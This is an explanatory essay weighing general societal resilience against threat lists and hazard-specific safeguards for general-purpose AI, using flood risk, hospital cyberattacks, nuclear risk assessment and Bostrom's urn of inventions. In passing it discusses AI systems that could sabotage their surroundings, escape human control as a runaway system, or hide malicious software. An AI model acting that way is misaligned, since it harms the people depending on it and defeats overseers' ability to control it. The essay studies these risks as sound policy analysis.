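# Open-ended hazards from general-purpose AI and the case for general resilience

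## Hazards, threat lists and resilience

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software, including work their makers never planned for. Their possible harms are just as varied, and people who study them disagree about how a society should prepare. Some would list the main dangers and build a safeguard against each. Others doubt that anyone can write such a list in time, and would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and public institutions against harm from any source. Both groups borrow much of their vocabulary from the study of natural disasters.

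### How a hazard becomes harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A river that can burst its banks is a hazard even in a dry year. The harm it causes also depends on exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is how much the hazard can reach, such as the houses, roads and people on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer in a flood. A brick house with its wiring set high in the walls would suffer less than a timber one with a boiler in the cellar. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, attributes disaster risk to the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. It counts human activity as a possible hazard, alongside natural processes, so the same framework applies easily to a technology.

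The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), published by UNISDR (now UNDRR), treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of a loss over a given period. As a simple illustration, suppose a river floods once in fifty years on average, 200 houses stand in its path, and a flood does £40,000 of damage to each. The expected loss is 1/50 × 200 × £40,000, or £160,000 a year. An upstream reservoir that made the flood a once-a-century event would halve that figure. Moving half the houses uphill would also halve it, as would raising floors and wiring so that each house lost only £20,000. Doing all three would reduce the expected loss to £20,000 a year. The multiplication is a simplification, since real floods vary in depth and real houses differ, but it shows why planners care about the distinction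 between the three factors. They can work on the river, on what stands beside it, on how well those things cope with water, or on all three at once.

### General-purpose AI, and a model that finds software flaws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A program that only plays chess would not qualify. The breadth comes from how developers build these models. Engineers feed a large and varied body of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, rather than writing instructions for each task. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The finished network's abilities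 depend on patterns in the data that nobody picked out individually, and they include some that the developers had not predicted. Other people then widen the range of tasks by training the model on their own material or connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic put to work on software security in April 2026, is a good example. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Anthropic ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into a collection of software projects and graded how badly each program failed. Two earlier models mostly caused milder kinds of crash, while Mythos Preview took full control of how the program ran in ten fully patched targets. Anthropic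 had not explicitly trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The three terms from the flood apply here too. The hazard is the capability, which harms nobody while people are using it to fix software. The exposure is the machines that run flawed programs and that an attacker can reach. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is Anthropic's update on its effort to secure important software before attackers had comparable models. It reports that by May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the slow part of the work was now checking, disclosing and patching them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and only 97 of them, about six per cent, had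 a confirmed patch. Some of those disclosures can only have been weeks old, so the share was bound to be low at first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at this work and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He too noticed that almost nothing had been patched, which leaves programs open to attack whichever model is best at finding the flaws.

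Vulnerability is what happens once an intruder is inside. Picture two hospitals running the same flawed program. One keeps its billing computers and its ward equipment on a single network and stores its only backups there too. The other separates the networks, keeps a copy of its records offline and has taught its nurses to work from paper charts. Their exposure is identical, yet the same attack might close the first hospital for a month and cost the second an unpleasant afternoon. (Security engineers use "vulnerability" for the flaw in the program itself, as Bengio and colleagues do in their glossary. The plain word "flaw" avoids the confusion.)

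### Threat lists and hazard-specific safeguards

AI companies and regulators have mostly approached such dangers through threat lists, which are written sets of named dangers that a company, law or government commits to assess and guard against. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

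A typical entry on a company's list is an if-then commitment to put certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The company's protections against this are automatic filters on what the model will discuss, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls that include protection against theft of the model. Other thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage their surroundings, and systems that could automate the research of large scientific teams.

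Bengio and colleagues found that most companies' threat lists concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also include other hazards, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination on Nvidia's list and child sexual exploitation on Cohere's. Omitting a danger does not necessarily mean that a company considers it unimportant. Anthropic, for example, describes its policy as addressing "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and handles other concerns in separate documents.

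The European Union's threat list is open-ended. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, commit to managing the large-scale risks of their most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks under five broad headings, including public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, economic security, animal welfare and the concentration of power. Much of the later argument depends on whether companies with a duty to keep looking will find new dangers soon enough.

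Many of the protections behind these lists are hazard-specific safeguards, which are measures that work against one named hazard. The standard example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, in which the manufacturer checks each requested sequence against known dangerous ones and holds back the matches. Screening may stop someone who wants to poison a city, but it is useless against a forged video or a blackout. The second hospital's paper charts, by contrast, help whether the computers went down because of a criminal, a burst pipe or a botched update. A practical way to tell the two kinds of measure apart is to ask whether anyone has to know the cause in advance for the measure to work.

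Most measures fall somewhere between specific and general. A stockpile of antibiotics covers many bacteria but no viruses. Even paper charts, which are useful whatever caused the computers to fail, help only with the loss of computers.

### What resilience means

Bengio and colleagues call a society resilient if its systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and harms from general-purpose AI. Each verb covers a different stage, and their examples for AI-assisted cyberattacks fit the hospital well.

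Resisting means making a shock less likely or less severe before it arrives. The hospital asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in, and has someone regularly check its systems for weak points. Absorbing means keeping essential work going during the shock. Infected machines disconnect themselves from the network while backup equipment keeps the intensive-care unit running. Recovering means getting back to normal. The hospital rebuilds its records from the offline copy without paying a ransom. Adapting means changing so that the next attack does less damage. The hospital reports what happened to a body that can warn others, and perhaps replaces the old software that let the intruder in.

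Bengio and colleagues leave "resist", one of the four terms, out of the shorter definition in their glossary, which changes what counts as resilience. Including it means that DNA screening, which they list as a way of resisting biological attacks, qualifies, while omitting it means that resilience begins only after something has gone wrong. The disaster-risk office keeps the word and adds others, including "accommodate" and "transform". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define resilience more narrowly, as a society's capacity to adapt. They describe that capacity as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses the risks, works out possible responses, carries them out, measures the results and starts again.

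General resilience is the capacity to withstand and recover from kinds of harm that nobody named in advance. A city that stockpiles smallpox vaccine, by contrast, becomes more resilient to one named threat. Bengio and colleagues say that measures can target specific risks or apply across many, and they list a group of cross-cutting measures alongside those for particular threats. The cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe shows how work on specific threats can also build general resilience. Each round starts from an identified risk and may well end in a narrow remedy, but the staff, money and institutions that sustain the cycle can be used to address the next risk, whatever it is.

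### Stopping a hazard at its source

The reservoir in the valley made floods rarer, which higher floors could not do. The equivalent for AI is to change which capabilities developers create or who gets to use them. Bernardi and colleagues call this capability modification. They contrast it with adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage that follows. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others, such as sea walls, prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

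They also lay out the steps from a new capability to its worst effects. A developer builds a system, it spreads, somebody uses it in a risky way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability modification targets the first two steps. Adaptation targets the other three, by making the harmful use harder or more expensive (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy). For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails that trick employees into handing over passwords. The model's developer might train it to refuse. The targeted organisation could keep staff contact details off the web, train employees to spot the emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

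Work at the source also limits beneficial uses, a drawback that sea walls and staff training mostly avoid. A model without detailed knowledge of viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists. Measures at the source and measures in society can each be narrow or broad, which gives four combinations.

| | Against one named hazard | Against many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| At the source, in the model or its release | Removing knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model | Releasing a new model in stages, to small groups first |
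| In society | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Offline backups, and staff who can work without computers |

The rows of the table overlap somewhat. Bengio and colleagues count outside audits before a model's release as a way for society to resist harm, though such an audit might well lead the developer to change the model. The table still helps to distinguish the claim that society should prepare for unnamed dangers from the claim that it should rely less on controlling the models themselves. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can accept either one without the other.

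General-purpose AI could cause many kinds of harm, and people disagree about where most of the effort to protect against them should go. One view is that the technology has too many uses for any list of threats, with a safeguard for each, to keep up, so society should mainly build a general capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The other view is that most of the risk of catastrophe (very large-scale harm, though authors use different thresholds) comes from a few domains, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting outside human control, and that most of the effort should go there.

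## The argument from open-ended hazards, premise by premise

The argument for putting general resilience first has five premises, though authors seldom state all five together.

1. General-purpose AI keeps producing new kinds of hazard.
2. Enough of the risk of catastrophe lies in kinds that nobody has yet listed.
3. Safeguards made one hazard at a time cannot keep pace.
4. General resilience reduces the harm from unlisted hazards.
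5. No other measure does so better.

Conclusion: society should put substantial effort into general resilience.

The argument is nicknamed "whack-a-mole" after an arcade game in which plastic moles pop up through holes in a cabinet and the player tries to hit each one with a mallet before it drops back. The moles come up faster than the player can move, which illustrates premise 3 fairly well. But the game has a fixed number of visible holes, so a team with a mallet over each one would always win. To match the argument, the game would need new holes that keep opening where nobody is looking, and some of the later moles would have to be big enough to destroy the arcade.

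### What survives if a premise is false

If premise 1 were false and AI stopped producing new kinds of hazard, threat lists could eventually be completed, and the sensible course would be to build a safeguard for each entry. There would still be some case for resilience, because safeguards sometimes fail. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that even prevention that is about 99 per cent reliable could contain every failure in a complex system. A hospital, for example, needs offline backups against familiar attacks as much as against novel ones. Many of the people who recommend resilience rely on this argument from imperfect safeguards.

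New hazards might also keep appearing without any of them being severe, which would make premise 2 false. A new kind of invoice scam every month, for example, would keep banks and the police busy without threatening a catastrophe. Resilience would then deserve a modest budget for everyday problems, and the large sums should go to dangers already identified.

How much unlisted risk is enough to favor general resilience depends on how well resilience works. Suppose a sum spent on hazard-specific safeguards removes a fraction *s* of the risk from listed hazards, and the same sum spent on general resilience removes a smaller fraction *r* of all risk. If unlisted hazards carry a share *u* of the total, the first option removes *s*(1 − *u*) of the total and the second removes *r*. Resilience is the better use of the money when *u* is greater than 1 − *r*/*s*. That threshold is half the total risk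 if resilience works half as well as the specific safeguards, and a fifth if it works four-fifths as well. In practice, the returns on either kind of spending fall as the budget grows, so a mixture could be best even when *u* is well below the threshold.

If premise 3 is false, and people can build each new safeguard in time, they should keep doing so and spend more on spotting hazards early. A threat list and a good team to search for new threats might be all that society needs. In the trial version of its safety framework, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised a dedicated workstream to find "unknown unknowns" and add them to its list. Not every company has made such a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes grades for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers of any kind before a model's release. One company's framework scored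 zero because it mentioned no procedure, internal or external, for finding new kinds of risk.

Premise 4 could fail for the worst hazards even if it holds for the rest, because measures such as paper charts help only if people survive to use them. One contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. If most unlisted hazards threaten extinction, the argument supports caution in building AI but gives very little support to resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes the opposite view, that resilience is an overlooked way to reduce even the risk of extinction from loss of control. It proposes preparing society for the emergency shutdown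 of critical infrastructure, which authorities might need to contain a runaway system. The reasoning is plausible, since a country that can manage for a week without its data centres is better able to switch them off. But the evidence on resilience in general is thin. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

Premise 5 compares resilience with the alternatives, one of which is slower AI development. Slower development would also reduce hazards that nobody has listed, because a model that nobody builds cannot cause unforeseen harm. If slowing down would work better, resilience would be the second choice, still worth funding in case governments never agree to slow down. But the premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. "Substantial effort" for resilience requires only that no alternative deserves all the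 funding, just as householders can buy both smoke alarms and insurance without settling which is better.

The argument also assumes that society is not already doing enough. In support, Mengesha argues that the benefits of preparation are spread across everyone, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down or maintain standby capacity, so each company has an incentive to leave the job to others.

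### Resilience instead of lists, or as well as lists

The argument has a strong form, which recommends resilience instead of threat lists, and a weak form, which recommends both. The strong form is much harder to defend, because its supporters have to show that safeguards against even a well-known threat such as synthetic smallpox are poor value. Supporters of the weak form only have to show that the lists leave a gap worth filling. Few published authors defend the strong form, and some of those who sound closest to it also want lists.

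*Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, is an early source for the idea that AI risks are many and partly unknown. He lists fears that include targeted manipulation, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power, and expects variants of many of them to arrive at the same time. One of his reasons is that institutions often depend on people pursuing a stand-in for the real goal rather inefficiently. Candidates for the American presidency, for example, seek electoral votes, which works as long as winning votes and governing well go together. AI could make the pursuit of many stand-ins far more efficient at once, which might break parts of society that nobody was worried about.

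Sohl-Dickstein thinks some of the greatest risks are probably "things we haven't even thought of yet", which amounts to accepting premises 1 and 2. But he concludes that "We should prioritize identifying new risks", which calls for a longer list of risks. He comes closer to arguing for resilience when he warns that early harms could damage society's ability to deal with later ones.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, drew a policy conclusion from the same worry in the same summer. If general-purpose systems keep improving quickly, it may be "impossible to predict and ultimately mitigate the full spectrum of risks". The guide supports the weak form of the argument, recommending both measures for particular risks in particular sectors and measures that reduce harm in any setting.

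In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues called for societal adaptation as "a crucial complement" to changing the models themselves, but their reasons have little to do with unlisted hazards. They expect control at the source to get harder because models are getting cheaper to train. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. They add that users can strip out safeguards and that thieves can steal models. They also write that planning an adaptation "begins with a threat model", an account of how a particular system could lead to a particular harm, so someone has to name the hazard before planning can start.

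*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the paper's authors, uses road safety as an example of success. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But cars had been visibly killing people for decades by then, so the example is weak evidence about hazards that nobody has noticed.

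*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made resilience a main policy rather than only a supplement. They argue that approaches that depend on assessing risks in advance suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to establish before people use a system. They would presumably also dismiss the calculation with *r*, *s* and *u*, because they think estimates of AI risk have neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model behind them. In their view, this is why forecasters' numbers can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

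Yet Narayanan and Kapoor include "developing defenses against identified AI risks" among their resilience measures, so they still see a use for lists of known risks. They reject, "with limited exceptions", nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They firmly prefer measures in society to measures at the source, but accept both general and specific ones. They also rely little on premise 1. They expect existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, to work just as well when the terrorist has used a chatbot. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend improving society's response to AI risks "regardless of when or where they occur", which concerns unknown timing and place more than unknown kinds of risk.

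Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also prefers resilience to nonproliferation, and relies even more on foresight. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she wants governments to use the defender's lead, the time after defenders get a new capability and before attackers do, when "we know what bad actors will soon be able to use AI for". Her plan therefore works best for hazards that somebody has already identified. She excludes loss of control from it, and if several novel threats arrived within a few years, amid other upheavals, she would not "particularly like our chances". The open-ended argument is supposed to address those conditions.

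*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, comes closer to the strong form. It recommends "resilience over control, adaptation over prediction". But its main target is mass surveillance, and it also says that democracies should not ignore emerging risks. Its argument is compatible with screening orders for synthetic DNA.

In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen goes further, arguing that a much faster pace of science would uncover "many currently unsuspected threats, latent in nature", and that guardrails on a model cannot contain them for long. His example is Evo 2, a biological model whose training data excluded viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. Its makers also released the model openly, so anyone with the missing data could probably teach it what they had left out.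 Nielsen would rather secure the world outside the model, much as societies manage fire through things like building materials and detection instead of trying to make matches that can't burn down a house. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

Even Nielsen supports technical work on the models, though as something "subsidiary to an overriding goal". His examples also weaken the case for dropping lists of hazards. Fire codes address a hazard known since prehistory, and his two biological defences, wearable pathogen detectors and buildings designed to keep pathogens out, would be useless against a cyberattack. Each of these measures covers many threats of one kind, but someone still has to identify that kind of threat.

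The weak form is close to standard among official bodies and policy researchers. Bengio and colleagues say that resilience efforts "complement" technical safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes resilience as necessary, "particularly when prevention is difficult", and organises much of the work by named threat (biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake). In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) pairs resilience with risk management because damaging incidents may become a permanent feature of life with AI. Mengesha thinks companies badly neglect what happens after prevention fails, but says this "does not weaken the case for prevention".

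*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the sharpest case against hazard lists as such. It criticises regulators for assuming that AI harms can be "identified, enumerated, and mitigated" by simple chains of reasoning. This criticism supports premises 1 and 3 but does not settle whether resilience would work any better than lists.

### The rival argument

The case for concentrating on a few domains also has five premises.

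1. Most of the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI lies in a few domains that people have already listed.
2. Other hazards will mostly be small enough, or slow enough, for society to adapt as they appear.
3. Safeguards for the listed domains can be ready in time.
4. Those safeguards greatly reduce the risk.
5. No other measure reduces the risk of catastrophe more for the same effort.

Conclusion: most of the effort should go to those few domains.

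*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest reasons for keeping a threat list short. Holden Karnofsky was choosing "tripwires", the capabilities that trigger if-then commitments. To qualify, a capability must have a plausible route to harm, be hard to guard against, and have either a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. His list has six tripwires in four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes the automation of AI research.

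Large-scale fraud is his example of what the damage test excludes, and it also illustrates premise 2 of the rival argument. A model might be very good at fraud, but the first incidents would prompt banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before losses became too large.

Karnofsky's support for premise 1 is less certain. He took his four domains from earlier proposals, nearly all of which fell within them, and he set aside the more speculative capabilities. He also noted that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of how any of his tripwires would lead to disaster. His list is a reasonable guide to where costly preparations should start, but it cannot establish how much risk lies elsewhere because he did not set out to look there.

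OpenAI's selection rules have a similar limit. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A hazard that nobody has described cannot be measured, so it would not qualify, however severe it turned out to be. The rules are a sensible way to decide what to test now, but the short list they produce is poor evidence that the risk is concentrated in a few categories.

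The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "most" of the risk can lie in a few domains while "enough" lies outside them. If the listed domains accounted for 70 per cent of the risk, general resilience would still be the better investment whenever it worked more than 70 per cent as well as the specific safeguards. The rival argument also depends on some resilience, because its second premise assumes that somebody can adapt. Karnofsky's banks can adapt because the first frauds are small, visible and survivable, and because the banks have money and staff to spare. If a hazard first appeared as a catastrophe, they would have no smaller cases to learn from, and several new hazards at once might use up the staff.

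## What it means for hazards to be open-ended

Calling AI hazards open-ended can mean that there are a great many of them, that they are hard to predict, or that nobody could list them all even in principle. Writers often conflate these claims. A society would respond to each one differently, and only the third gives much support to general resilience.

### Many, hard to predict, or impossible to list

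Drug interactions are numerous but not open-ended. A pharmacy that stocks 1,000 medicines has 499,500 possible pairs, too many for a pharmacist to memorise, but a computer can store what is known about each pair and check every prescription against it. If AI hazards were like this, the answer would be a longer list and more people to work through it. Long catalogues of AI risks are evidence that the hazards are numerous, but not that they are open-ended.

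A hazard can also be on everybody's list and still be hard to predict. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen recounts, because they thought that one of the two forms of lithium inside would stay inert. The fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nobody needed a list to know that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous. What would have helped was a wider safety margin, such as a larger evacuation zone. (The lithium reaction itself was a real surprise, so whether the designers had "listed" the hazard depends on how finely one describes it.)

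*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a hazard that people could not have listed in advance. On an imaginary planet, the atmosphere is carbon dioxide and the sands are magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use the oxygen. An intense spark and a little extra oxygen could set the sands alight, and the fire would consume everything in its path. The inhabitants could not list this danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then anyone with the same knowledge could start the fire.

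Even the magnesium fire is unlistable only for a time, since a chemist could describe it in a paragraph, as Nielsen did. The claim that some hazards would be impossible to list however much people knew is therefore very hard to defend. Premise 1 needs only the weaker claim that some hazards are impossible to list with the knowledge people have before the harm begins.

That weaker claim is hard to test because giving an example of an unlisted hazard adds it to the list. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) presents the same difficulty as a paradox about persuasion. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, then by definition finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. Every list written by humans would omit any routes that only more intelligent systems could find, but the paradox cannot show that such routes exist.

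Nielsen cites the historical example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The physicist Leo Szilard had already thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Leahy's mistake therefore shows that a well-informed person can dismiss a hazard that someone else has described, which is different from failing to foresee a hazard that nobody has described.

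### Unplanned abilities and combinations

New hazards can come from abilities that appear in a model without anyone designing them, as Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such abilities tend to improve together. A model that becomes good at writing malicious software probably becomes good at hiding it too. Still, such unplanned abilities mostly make hazards hard to predict. Developers can test a finished model before they release it and add what they find to the list, provided they think of the right tests.

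Combinations are harder to test for because a model's effects depend on the tools it can use, the people who use it and the other systems it meets, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly. Ten components can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Most are harmless, but an analyst who has listed every component may still never examine a dangerous one.

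*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help police catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian government could use the same system to find its opponents. The system might also reveal where a rival state hides its nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence between the two states. The hazard depends on who owns the system and what else exists in the world at the time.

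### The urn of inventions

AI may also help people invent other technologies, which could be dangerous even if every AI system behaved perfectly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

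Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, meaning a technology that is harmful but does not destroy civilization, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and some metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have led dismissed researchers to guess at the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes to find more, which Bostrom calls the optimistic version.

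Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and at global cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

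A long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that inventions that would destroy civilisation are rare. It is weak evidence about future inventions, because they may be much more powerful, and because only a civilisation that has survived its past inventions can count them.

In a similar thought experiment, Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether any simple recipe would let a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, build a device that destroys the world. He calls such things "recipes for ruin". One common reply is that a substance able to freeze all the oceans on contact, like the one in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, would have formed by chance by now if it were possible. Nielsen answers that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have ever formed by chance, whereas a designer who understood water could search for the dangerous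 ones. He adds that something a little similar has already happened. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a way of turning sunlight into energy that gave off oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

If such recipes exist, a disaster still requires that AI can find them, that model safeguards fail to keep them from people, and that somebody is willing and able to use one. Nielsen strongly doubts that any of these barriers will hold. But he also describes limits on what AI could discover. Some problems may be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence, some need expensive equipment, and some need experiments because the answer depends on accidents of history. For example, an AI could not deduce how the human body works from physics alone. He expects AI to progress fastest where people already have very accurate theories, and cites public-key cryptography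 as an earlier discovery that was implicit in existing ideas.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls advanced AI a "supercharger" that might quickly find recipes that would otherwise take centuries to discover. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. The example also supports making lists of hazards, because researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in the journal *Science* and abandoned the work before anyone had made such an organism.

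Much of the disagreement stems from differing intuitions. Nielsen finds that imaginative scientists with broad knowledge of technology often think recipes for ruin are plausible, while other people cannot conceive of one. He calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. In his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction, and by 1960 they plausibly could.

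A black ball would not necessarily favour general resilience either. Bostrom writes that targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, would protect against a limited set of black balls. He thinks a general capacity to deal with the kind that lets anyone cause mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention. If bombs were as easy to make as in his story, offline backups and spare hospital beds would help very little.

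### How engineers list failures in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have one of the most thorough methods for working out what could go wrong with a machine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the steps. Analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. Then they list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each happens.

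An event tree works forward from the initiating event. It branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail, so each path through the tree is one possible accident. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a system to the smaller failures that could cause it. The branches meet at AND gates, where everything below must fail, and at OR gates, where one failure is enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. The power supply fails one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling therefore fails about 11 times in 10,000. If the operators then fail to connect a backup one time in ten, this path leads to core damage about once in nine million years (1/1,000 ×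 11/10,000 × 1/10). The analysts repeat this for every path they have identified and add up the results. They also learn where to spend money, since the shared power supply causes ten times as many failures as the two pumps failing together.

The total leaves out any accident that nobody thought of, however much that accident adds to the real risk. Engineers who treat the total as the whole risk are making a closed-world assumption, which is that nothing outside the model can happen. In guidance published in 2017, the NRC calls uncertainty about what the model omits "completeness uncertainty". Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from an omission they know about, such as earthquakes at a plant that has no earthquake study. For omissions they don't know about, the guidance relies on other methods, such as safety margins, which can protect a plant against accidents that nobody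 listed.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimated how much the lists had missed. The first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's commercial reactors had three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. At Three Mile Island the main reason was poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, and at Chernobyl it was human errors that analysts did not then model. Only Fukushima came from a known risk. The comparison is rough because the study was about American reactors and two of the accidents happened elsewhere. Even so, if the predicted rate had held worldwide, the chance of three or more melts would have been only about 4 per cent.

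Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps in spaceflight. Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment of known risks would have shown. The ratio was about ten for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about one for the American Delta, which used parts already proven on an older rocket. Novelty seems to have greatly affected the ratio. These ratios include known risks that people underrated, so they overstate the share that was unlisted. The probability of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each fault as it appeared, a way of learning that depends on people surviving the failures.

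### Why the method fits AI badly

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They argue that general-purpose AI breaks the closed-world assumption because it has broad abilities and works in open-ended settings. Unlike a pump, a model that writes software, gives advice and operates other programs has no short list of ways to fail, and some of its errors look like correct answers.

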